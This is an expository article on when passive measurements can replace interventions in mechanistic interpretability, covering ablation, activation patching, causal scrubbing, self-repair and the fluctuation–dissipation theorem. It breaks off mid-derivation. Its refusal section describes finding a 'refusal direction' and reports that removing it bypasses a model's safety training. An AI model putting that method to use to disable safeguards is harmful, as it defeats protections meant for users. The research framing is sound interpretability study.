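# When passive correlation can stand in for active intervention in model interpretability

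## Passive measurements and interventions on a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability studies which quantities inside a trained neural network carry which information, and how the network computes its outputs from them. Researchers collect evidence in two ways. In a passive measurement, they run the network, or draw samples of it, record the numbers that appear inside, and compute a statistic such as a correlation. In an intervention, they set some internal number, or some share of the training data, to a value they choose and record what changes. Interventions give more direct evidence about cause and effect, but they tend to take more computation, because testing the parts of a network one at a time takes at least one new run for each part, and testing the training data may take a new round of training. It would therefore be useful to know when a correlation alone would give the same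 answer as an intervention. For some systems this agreement is mathematically guaranteed, but for most measurements on real networks the only evidence is how often the two methods have agreed so far.

### One prompt inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every possible next token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin".

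On the way to that answer the transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, so that something about "Dallas" can reach the final "is". It also contains a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, and overwrite nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer $\ell$ as

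$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the total once attention has made its addition. After the last layer a final matrix converts the vector into one score per token, the token's logit, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities.

The weights are the entries of the network's matrices, and they stay the same for every prompt once training ends. The activations are the numbers that parts of the network produce on a particular prompt. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes the activations, and the answer becomes "Sacramento". A component is any named part of the network, such as an attention head, a layer, or a direction in the space of activations. *Structural Inference* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, for a subset of the weights, such as all those belonging to one head.

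For a context $x$ and the token $y$ that came next, the loss of a network with weights $w$ is $-\log p(y \mid x, w)$. If the next token is "Austin", a network that gives it a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. The average loss over the whole distribution of text is $L(w)$, in the notation of *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026). Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that lower this average, using a large sample of text called the training data.

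### Recording without changing anything

The simplest passive measurement is to record one component's activation on each of a few thousand prompts and correlate it with an output, such as the logit of "Austin". Researchers can also compare two components by computing the covariance of their activations, which is the average product of the activations' deviations from their means.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on recorded activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether the text concerns Texas. High accuracy means that the property can be decoded from those activations, but it does not show whether anything later in the network uses the information. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) likewise distinguishes structure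 that an observer can find in activations from structure that drives performance.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions such that each activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of a few of them, $h \approx Dz$ with most entries of $z$ equal to zero. Each direction is a feature, and researchers name it by looking at the texts on which its entry in $z$ is large. Lindsey and colleagues used a related method, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, which approximates all of the model's MLPs. On the Dallas prompt, they labelled some of the active features "Texas", although the word does not occur in the prompt.

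Researchers can also compute passive statistics across sets of weights instead of across individual prompts. They sample many sets of weights close to the trained ones, favouring sets with low loss, then compute quantities for each set and take their covariances across the sets. This counts as passive because no one sets a particular weight to a chosen value, though the sampling can take a lot of computation.

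### Changing something

Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input. Activation patching runs the network on one input while inserting an activation recorded on another. Causal scrubbing extends this to test a whole hypothesis about how a network works. Steering adds a chosen vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations while the network runs. A researcher can also edit the weights, or change the proportions of the training data and retrain.

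The presence of the "Texas" features fits two explanations equally well. The model may first work out the state and then its capital, or it may have memorised the whole sentence and activate "Texas" as a side effect. To distinguish between these explanations, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" features, left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged, and made the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features they had found with the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". They conclude that the model does use two-step reasoning here, alongside some shortcut.

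To suppress a group in this experiment, the researchers clamped it to a negative multiple of its original value. These features don't take such values on ordinary text, so passive data would not include them. When the researchers swapped in places other than US states, the model's answer sometimes changed only after a stronger intervention. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing model, points out that an effect that appears under only one type of corruption may be a side effect of that corruption, so a single type of intervention is weak evidence on its own.

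### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which an output would change if an activation moved by a tiny amount from its current value. Computing it takes an ordinary run and one backward pass through the network, without altering any activation. A gradient is neither a passive measurement nor an intervention, because it describes the effect of an infinitesimal intervention that nobody carries out.

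Researchers often stretch this into an estimate for a larger change. If $M$ is the output of interest, and a component has activation $h^{\text{clean}}$ on one input and $h^{\text{corrupt}}$ on another, then the effect of patching is approximately

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\cdot\left(h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corrupt}}\right).$$

This method, attribution patching, assumes that the output changes linearly between the two activations, which may be far from true. Suppose an output equals $\max(0, h-1)$ and $h$ is currently 0.5. The gradient is zero, which correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change in $h$. But setting $h$ to 3 raises the output from 0 to 2.

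### Pearl's three levels and the case of refusal

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes them as seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what a symptom reveals about a disease, doing covers whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache, and imagining covers what would have happened had one acted differently. Evidence from one level is not in general enough to answer a question at the next.

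*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request. Let $y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and let $h$ be the representation at some layer.

**Association** means that $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$, so $h$ helps to predict refusal. This shows that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not yet that the layer computes refusal. The association could be confounded, because an earlier layer could encode another concept that drives both $h$ and the refusal. Harmfulness is one candidate. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) cites work from 2025 which found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, at different token positions. The usual method for finding a "refusal direction" does not separate the two. *Refusal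 Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), following a 2024 method of Andy Arditi and colleagues, records activations at the last token of 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length one. The two sets of prompts differ in harmfulness by design, and in refusal only because the model tends to refuse the harmful ones.

In an intervention, a researcher sets the representation $h$ to a value $\tilde h$ and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$. The $do$ notation indicates that the researcher set the value of $h$ rather than just observing it. Arditi and colleagues found that removing their direction bypassed the model's safety training and adding it induced refusals. These results support the claim that intervening on this direction changes refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues warn against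 further concluding that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

Later work supports the first warning. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) extracted directions for eleven categories of refusal. The directions differ geometrically, but steering along any of them had broadly similar effects on how often the models refused. The main difference was in the wording. *Refusal Register* measured the wording in Gemma-2-9B-IT, using prompts about the model itself. Adding a direction computed from harmful and normal prompts raised the frequency of content-safety words from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions. The model still refused, so counting only refusals would have missed this effect.

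The third level, the **counterfactual**, concerns a single event. For example, if a jailbreak worked on prompt $x_0$, we can ask whether the model would have refused on that occasion had $h$ been $\tilde h$. Chat models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the occasion includes the random draw. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) makes the draw explicit by describing it as adding a random number to each token's logit and outputting the token with the highest sum.

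In a made-up case, a model chooses between refusal, with logit 1.0, and compliance, with logit 0.5, so it refuses 62% of the time. On one run, adding the random numbers 0.2 and 1.1 to these logits gave sums of 1.2 and 1.6, and the model complied. If steering raises the refusal logit to 1.6, the refusal rate over many runs rises to 75%, which is the interventional answer. With the same random numbers, the sums become 1.8 and 1.6, so this run would have ended in refusal. Usually no one has kept the random numbers, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer which values could have produced the observed text. They also have to assume a particular form for the randomness, because two models can give the same outcome for every intervention and still differ in their counterfactuals.

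Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for activations in one forward pass. The weights are known and nothing is random before a token is chosen, so rerunning $x_0$ with one activation replaced gives the logits that would have followed. Their view is more plausible for claims about concepts such as harmfulness, for which no one has the equations.

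They also place gradients on the level of association, because computing one involves no manipulation. The label is defensible, but it groups gradients with correlations, which fail for a different reason. A correlation across prompts can come entirely from a confounder. A gradient has no confounder, because it is computed from the network's own equations with everything else upstream held fixed, but it poorly predicts the effect of a large change.

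Interpretability papers often seem to confuse these levels. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half the claims could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. That proportion is approximate because language models did most of the classifying, under human oversight.

### What varies in a correlation

A correlation requires something that varies, and in work on neural networks there are several candidates.

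| What varies | What stays fixed | Example of a passive statistic | Intervention it might replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations over inputs | The weights | Correlation, across prompts, between a head's activation and the logit of "Austin" | Ablating, patching or steering that head |
| Weights over samples | The training data and the architecture | Covariance, across sampled weights, between a measure of one component and the loss on a group of texts | Giving those texts slightly more weight in training |
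| Trained models over training runs | The training recipe, apart from its random seed | Correlation, across runs, between an early internal measurement and final behaviour | Altering the measured property early in training, then training to the end |

The rows are easy to mix up because the same attention head can appear in all of them. Susceptibilities are based on covariances over sampled weights. According to *Patterning* (2026), they measure how internal structure changes if the data distribution shifts slightly towards some chosen texts. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) adds that where the covariance is zero, this reweighting leaves the average of the tracked quantity unchanged. We can't infer from a zero covariance whether ablating the head would change the answer to the Dallas prompt. The average is also taken over sampled weights near one trained network, so whether a fresh training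 run on the altered data would end up in the same place has to be tested by experiment.

Variation over training runs of a network can also be confused with variation over runs of an interpretability method. Barez and colleagues recommend checking that findings agree across random seeds, but the seeds can belong to the method, as when someone trains two sparse autoencoders on the same network. Agreement between the autoencoders shows that the method is stable, but not that a second network, trained from scratch, would contain the same features.

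### Which intervention, and how large

A correlation can replace only a specified intervention of a specified size, so calling it "causal" or "merely correlational" is too coarse. The specification has to name the quantity to set, its new value, the inputs or data involved, and the output to record. The question "Does this direction control refusal?" leaves most of that open. A researcher could add one hundredth of the refusal direction at layer 14 on ordinary prompts and record the average change in the logit of a refusal, or delete the direction altogether on jailbreak prompts and count harmful answers. These are different interventions, and a statistic that predicts the effect of the first may be useless for predicting the effect of the second.

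The size of an intervention matters because the best guarantee, the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, covers only very small changes in systems whose states follow a particular kind of probability distribution. Many interventions that interpretability researchers care about are large. Clamping the "Texas" features to negative values, for example, sets them to values never recorded on ordinary prompts, so a correlation computed from those prompts can predict the effect only by extrapolation.

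## What ablation, activation patching and causal scrubbing measure

Each intervention measures something specific about the network, and under some conditions the result is misleading. Two ways of ablating the same attention head can give different results, and both can differ from what the head contributes when the network runs without intervention. Researchers still usually treat the result of an ablation or a patch as correct when they check a passive measurement against it.

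### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The three kinds of ablation differ only in what they replace the activation with. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses an average over some dataset, and resample ablation uses the activation from a randomly picked input. Which replacement is used can determine the result.

Suppose a component's activation $h$ is 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, and a later part of the network computes $(h-10)^2$. The result is 1 on every input, so the network does not use the difference between 9 and 11. Resample ablation leaves the result at 1. Mean ablation sets $h$ to 10, a value it never takes, and the result drops to 0. Zero ablation raises the result to 100. Of the three methods, only resample ablation correctly shows that the network does not use the information in $h$.

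*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 Redwood Research post by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, defends resampling. It argues that when researchers call a component unimportant for a task, they usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work equally well with any number in its place. A randomly drawn activation keeps the component's usual range of values and breaks only the link to the current input, while zero and mean ablation replace the network under study with a slightly different one.

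Ablations also differ in size, often without anyone having chosen the size. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them on a common scale using pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. If a component has activation $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, let $m$ be the midpoint and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Overwriting the activation with a value $v$ then gives a dose of

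$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes everything that distinguishes the two statements, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. If a component has activation 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, zero ablation on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which goes well past the swap. For a pair with activations 6 and 5, the dose is −11. If the dataset mean is 4, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 for the first pair and −3 for the second. Ablating this component across a dataset therefore applies a different intervention to every prompt, and on some prompts it is an exaggerated reversal. Resampling has the same problem because the dose depends on which input supplies the replacement.

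### Activation patching

Patching starts from two prompts that should lead to different answers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the network on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean run) and stores the activation of one head, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt (the corrupted run). The patched run repeats the Colosseum prompt with the stored activation in place of the head's own. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

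| Run | Prompt | Source of the head's activation | Logit of "Paris" minus logit of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Eiffel Tower | Eiffel Tower | 3.0 |
| Corrupted | Colosseum | Colosseum | −2.0 |
| Patched | Colosseum | Eiffel Tower | 1.0 |

The two unpatched runs are 5.0 apart and the patch covers 3.0 of that, so it restores 60% of the difference. (Attribution patching, the gradient method, tries to predict this number without the patched run.)

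Patching in the other direction, by inserting the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run, might lower the score only from 3.0 to 2.5, or 10% of the difference. Both results can be right if two heads carry the landmark's location and later layers need it from only one of them. Supplying the location through one head then restores much of the answer, while removing it from one head has little effect. So the 60% measures how sufficient this head is for the answer, and the 10% measures how necessary it is.

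Patching and ablation sometimes agree. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applied both to the heads of TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. On a multiplication dataset, the effects of patching and of ablating heads 0 and 1 both peaked at layers 12 and 13. Attention entropy, a passive measure of how concentrated a head's attention is, matched the ablation results less well. At layer 0, heads 0 and 2 both had an entropy of 0.22, but only ablating head 2 had a large effect.

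### Causal scrubbing

An explanation of how a network does something usually involves several components and the connections between them. Causal scrubbing tests the whole explanation at once. The researcher writes the network as a graph of computations, draws a second, simpler graph of the steps the network supposedly carries out, and matches each step to a part of the network. If the explanation is right, any unmatched part is irrelevant.

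In Redwood Research's introductory example, the input includes three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A of the network checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, part D checks whether at least one of them does, and part C and the third number don't matter. If this is true, swapping in activations from other runs should often be harmless. On the input (5, 6, 7), A's activation can come from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. C's activation can come from any run.

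The algorithm makes as many such swaps as the hypothesis permits, working backwards from the output. To produce D's contribution for a given input, it picks a random input on which D should have the same value. To produce A's contribution to D, it picks yet another input that agrees with that one about A, and it continues in this way until it reaches the bottom of the graph. In one of Redwood's tests a single output drew on up to 51 different inputs. The score is the share of performance that survives:

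$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the normal network, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after all the swaps, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when someone shuffles the correct answers among the inputs.

Redwood tested causal scrubbing on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to their main hypothesis, three heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Two further hypotheses described where the pair and the third head get their information. Testing the main hypothesis together with the one about the pair recovered 88% of performance, compared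 with 84% for the one about the third head and 72% for both. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more opportunities to fail.

Redwood also studied induction, in which a model that has seen "AB" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". The standard account of how a two-layer network does this recovered only 35%. Redwood raised this to 86% by letting the relevant heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, adding some paths for information, and treating three first-layer heads as a special case.

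A low score shows that something in the hypothesis is wrong or missing, but a high score is weaker evidence that the hypothesis is right. If two features always occur together in the dataset, they permit the same swaps, so the test can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. Errors in a hypothesis can also raise its score. Suppose two terms inside the network are always equal, both +1 or both −1, and their sum is noise that harms the output in proportion to its square. That square is always 4. A hypothesis that wrongly treats the terms as independent lets the algorithm draw them from different inputs, and the average square drops to 2. The scrubbed network now performs better because it has lost a real correlation, and this improvement can hide damage elsewhere. If the hypothesis leaves out a circuit that suppresses a useful shortcut, scrubbing that circuit also improves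 the loss on inputs where the shortcut works. Redwood suggest letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would change the score most.

Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. One of its developers later wrote that it is a nuisance to implement and that it makes explanations look bad because, in the developer's view, they are bad. Another commenter replied that it had worked reasonably well on very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

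### When later layers compensate

A component can affect the output directly, by adding something to the residual stream that raises or lowers a logit, or indirectly, by changing what later components do. The direct effect of an ablation is the change in the output if every later component keeps its value from the original run. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which is the change in the output when later components can respond to the ablation.

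The direct effect can almost be calculated from a recording. The residual stream is a sum, so multiplying one component's recorded output by the network's final matrix gives its contribution to each logit, except that a normalisation step just before the final matrix divides the whole vector by a number proportional to its length. If that number stays at its original value, the recorded contribution equals the direct effect of zero ablation with the sign reversed, so the passive measurement is an exact substitute for this one intervention.

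McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues compared the recorded contribution with the total effect in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they resample-ablated every attention and MLP layer with replacement activations from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the recorded contribution. This is surprising because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers.

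Later layers were making up for the loss. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally reduce the logit of the leading token, reduced it less. Around the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, so a small ablation effect doesn't show that a component contributed nothing.

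The regularity doesn't hold in general. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and resample ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is about 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and the correct token's logit sometimes rose after the ablation. For some heads with a sizeable direct effect, that effect had no clear relation to the result of ablating them.

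Part of this turned out to be arithmetic. Removing a head usually shortens the residual vector, so the network divides by a smaller number, $S'$ instead of $S$, and everything that remains grows. If nothing else responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. With a logit of 15, a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02 and a lost contribution of 0.5, the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% rescaling has hidden more than half of the loss. For one head of the small model Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation of another head in that model's last layer could even raise the correct logit on tokens where the head had been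 supporting it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. They advise avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation fixed while ablating.

They attribute another part of the repair to individual neurons that were already offsetting the head's effect. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one, responding to it, subtracts $0.7x$. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ rather than $x$. The $0.7x$ difference looks like repair, although no backup component has become active.

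Whether compensation generally works like this matters for passive measurement. Recordings of ordinary runs will contain some trace of an opposing component that is active all along, but may contain no trace of a backup that activates only when another component is disrupted.

Layers do oppose each other to some extent in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, recorded what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers, but not layers further apart, tended to write in opposing directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). For independent random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of their main model, even −0.1 would be about six standard deviations below the mean. This correlation can't show that one layer responds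 to another, because both read much of the same residual stream and could be reacting to a common cause. So they intervened by varying the strength of a layer's contribution, and the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, confirming what the correlation had suggested.

Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was there before. In four chat models they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the signal for judging a statement true or false. They then altered this signal by controlled doses and measured the contribution $E$ of other directions further on. Between the original value and the full swap, the response was close to a straight line,

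$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

with a reliably nonzero slope $\gamma$ for 68 of 81 directions. A component that switches on only after damage would show a flat stretch and then a rise. Of the 68, 52 had negative slopes, so they opposed the signal more the stronger it was. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two others with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change, but this doesn't contradict the earlier 30%, because swapping in a partner's value need not shorten the residual vector as deletion does. All of this concerns one task and one token position, so "in general" is still a conjecture.

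*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contrasting case in GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Three heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. Ablating all three changes the margin between the names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

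Gong and colleagues also prove that a dormant backup can look the same as a useless component. In the intact network, a head that outputs 1 only when a name mover's output falls below some threshold has the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone as a head that always outputs zero. So neither recordings nor single ablations can tell the two heads apart. A conditional ablation can, because it measures each head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best score computed from the intact network reached an AUC of 0.665. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, the AUC of the same ranking fell to about 0.40.

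These results conflict less than they appear to, because the proof concerns a backup with no activity at all, and real backups may be faintly active. When Ahmad and colleagues tested heads of the name-mover circuit in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten that their intervention could reach followed the straight line, all with negative slopes. But 0.665 is not far above chance, so if ordinary runs contain a trace of these backups, the usual scores are poor at detecting it.

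### Patching one direction within a component

Researchers often suspect that a concept occupies a single direction in a component's activation space. To test this, they can patch only that direction. If $v$ is a vector of length one, and the component has activations $h_A$ and $h_B$ on two prompts, the patched activation is

$$h_B + \left(v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B\right)v.$$

Makelov and colleagues show that patching an activation along a single direction can produce the expected change in the output even when the component plays no part in the behaviour. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the output equals the second. On prompts A and B, the activations are $h_A = (1, 0)$ and $h_B = (-1, 0)$, which differ only in the first coordinate, and later layers ignore that coordinate. Patching the whole component from A into B replaces $(-1, 0)$ with $(1, 0)$ and leaves the output at 0.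 Patching only along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(0, 1)$ and moves the output to 1, because it turns part of the difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second, setting the second to a value it never otherwise takes.

This can easily happen inside an MLP layer, because the layer's activations reach the rest of the network through a matrix that maps many directions to zero. Makelov and colleagues found a real instance on the name-mover task with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction that gives the desired output when patched. The direction it found was in an MLP layer that had appeared negligible in an earlier analysis of the circuit. Another direction they found for the same information did hold up under further tests, so they don't reject the method altogether.

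Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also covers explanations that anyone would find intuitive and desirable. They consider the examples from real models to be artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the patches. The definition is hard to settle because the network in the two-coordinate example can also be described with the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations along both directions then differ between the prompts and affect the output, but their effects cancel. On that description, $v$ does carry the information, and the patch only uncovers it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but think it implausible that so many MLP layers contain pairs that cancel perfectly. Both sides agree on what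 the patch does to the output. But the failure of the whole-component patch is strong evidence against the claim that the network normally uses $v$ to produce its answer.

The same algebra may explain why editing a model's weights can change a fact even in places where causal tracing indicates that the fact is not stored, as Hase and colleagues found in 2023. Causal tracing, a relative of activation patching, adds noise throughout a run and then restores one activation at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. Researchers had used it to locate facts, such as where the Eiffel Tower stands, and then edited the weights at that location to change them. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one weight edit, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway. Because tracing measures which activations restore an answer,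 rather than which weights can override it, a correlation that predicted tracing results perfectly could still be useless for choosing where to edit.

### Activations that the network never produces

The dormant pathway is one case of a wider problem. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching individual coordinates will produce activations outside the natural region for almost any shape of region. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the first coordinate of its rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes always contain the patched activations.

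They then measured the divergence in real models for three methods: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and DAS. In each case, the altered activations were further from natural ones than natural ones were from each other. That alone doesn't invalidate the interventions, because a change in directions that don't affect later layers doesn't affect the output.

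Their small example network shows when it does matter. Three hidden units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. The two natural class-A inputs score 0.25 and 0.5, and the two class-B inputs score 0. Adding the difference between the class averages to the class-B activations gives scores of 0.5 and 0.25, so both flip to class A and the intervention appears to succeed completely. But the score of 0.5 comes entirely from the third hidden unit, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. This is visible only in the hidden units, not in the output. In an extended version of the example, the same intervention still produces class A in some contexts but produces a third class in others, so testing it in a few contexts might miss the side effect.

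Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training DAS to keep patched activations close to natural ones that have the intended properties. On synthetic data, this cut their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while patching accuracy stayed above 99%. A smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely, but it doesn't rule them out.

### When interventions disagree

After choosing a component to intervene on, researchers must still decide which of its connections to cut, and that decision can change the result. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) intervened on the retrieval heads of Pythia-410M in two ways. When these heads were fully ablated, selected backup heads contributed more to the output on average. When only the retrieval heads' direct contribution to the inputs of selected later heads was removed, the change in the backup heads was near zero or slightly negative. The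 two experiments support opposite conclusions about whether the backup heads respond to the retrieval heads.

Suppose a passive score gives these backups no weight, so it disagrees with full ablation and agrees with the path cut. The score then can't stand in for full ablation, but it may still measure something causal. McGrath and colleagues' recorded contributions are a clearer example, since they poorly predict the total effect of ablating a layer but match its direct effect by construction.

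This doesn't excuse every failed correlation. There are so many possible interventions that almost any score will agree with one of them by chance, so the researcher has to fix the component, the output, the dose and the paths left open before making the comparison. If the score then fails, the failure counts against the score unless separate evidence shows that the intervention itself went wrong, such as a change in normalisation or a hidden unit that is active only under the patch.

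## Cases in which a covariance equals a response

For a few kinds of system, we can specify an intervention in advance and prove that a covariance equals its effect. Two such results apply to neural networks. The fluctuation–dissipation theorem applies when the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution and the intervention slightly changes the training data. Stein's lemma applies when activations follow a Gaussian distribution and the intervention adds the same small amount to an activation on every input. Both proofs take only a few lines and show why neither result extends to ablation.

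### The fluctuation–dissipation theorem

In physics, a Boltzmann distribution gives each state of a system a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta H}$. Here $H$ is the state's energy, and $\beta$, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the system favours low energies. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, apply the same form to a neural network, with the loss in place of the energy. A set of weights $w$ then has the probability density

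$$p(w) = \frac{e^{-n\beta L(w)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-n\beta L(w)}\,dw,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. They also include a prior, a factor that favours some weights before any data arrive, but it plays no part in the argument.

Now replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution with some other texts. If $L'$ is the average loss on those texts and $\Delta L = L' - L$, the loss on the mixture is $L + \varepsilon\,\Delta L$. Let $\phi$ be an observable, meaning any quantity computed from the weights. Its average under the new distribution is

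$$\langle\phi\rangle_\varepsilon = \frac{\int \phi\, e^{-n\beta(L+\varepsilon\Delta L)}\,dw}{\int e^{-n\beta(L+\varepsilon\Delta L)}\,dw}.$$

To find the response to a very small change, differentiate this at $\varepsilon = 0$. The numerator contributes $-n\beta\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle$ and the denominator contributes $+n\beta\langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle$, so

$$\left.\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -n\beta\left(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\right) = -n\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L).$$

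Elliott and Murfet define the susceptibility as this derivative divided by $n\beta$, which makes it equal to $-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L)$. The covariance uses only weights sampled under the original data. If sampled weights with high $\phi$ tend to have high loss on the new texts, adding those texts to the training data lowers the average $\phi$.

A version for a finite dataset follows in the same way. If we give training example $i$ slightly more weight in the loss, the average of $\phi$ changes at the rate $-\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ell_i)$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on that example. This formula is exact for a dataset of any size.

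In both versions, the intervention changes the data and then lets the weights settle into the new distribution, so the theorem does not predict the effect of ablating a head in a given network.

### A loss with one weight

Suppose the network has a single weight and $L = \lambda w^2/2$. The Boltzmann distribution is then a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/(n\beta\lambda)$. Suppose also that the loss on the new texts is twice as steep, so $\Delta L = \lambda w^2/2$ as well. Mixing them in multiplies the loss by $1+\varepsilon$, and the true average of $w^2$ becomes

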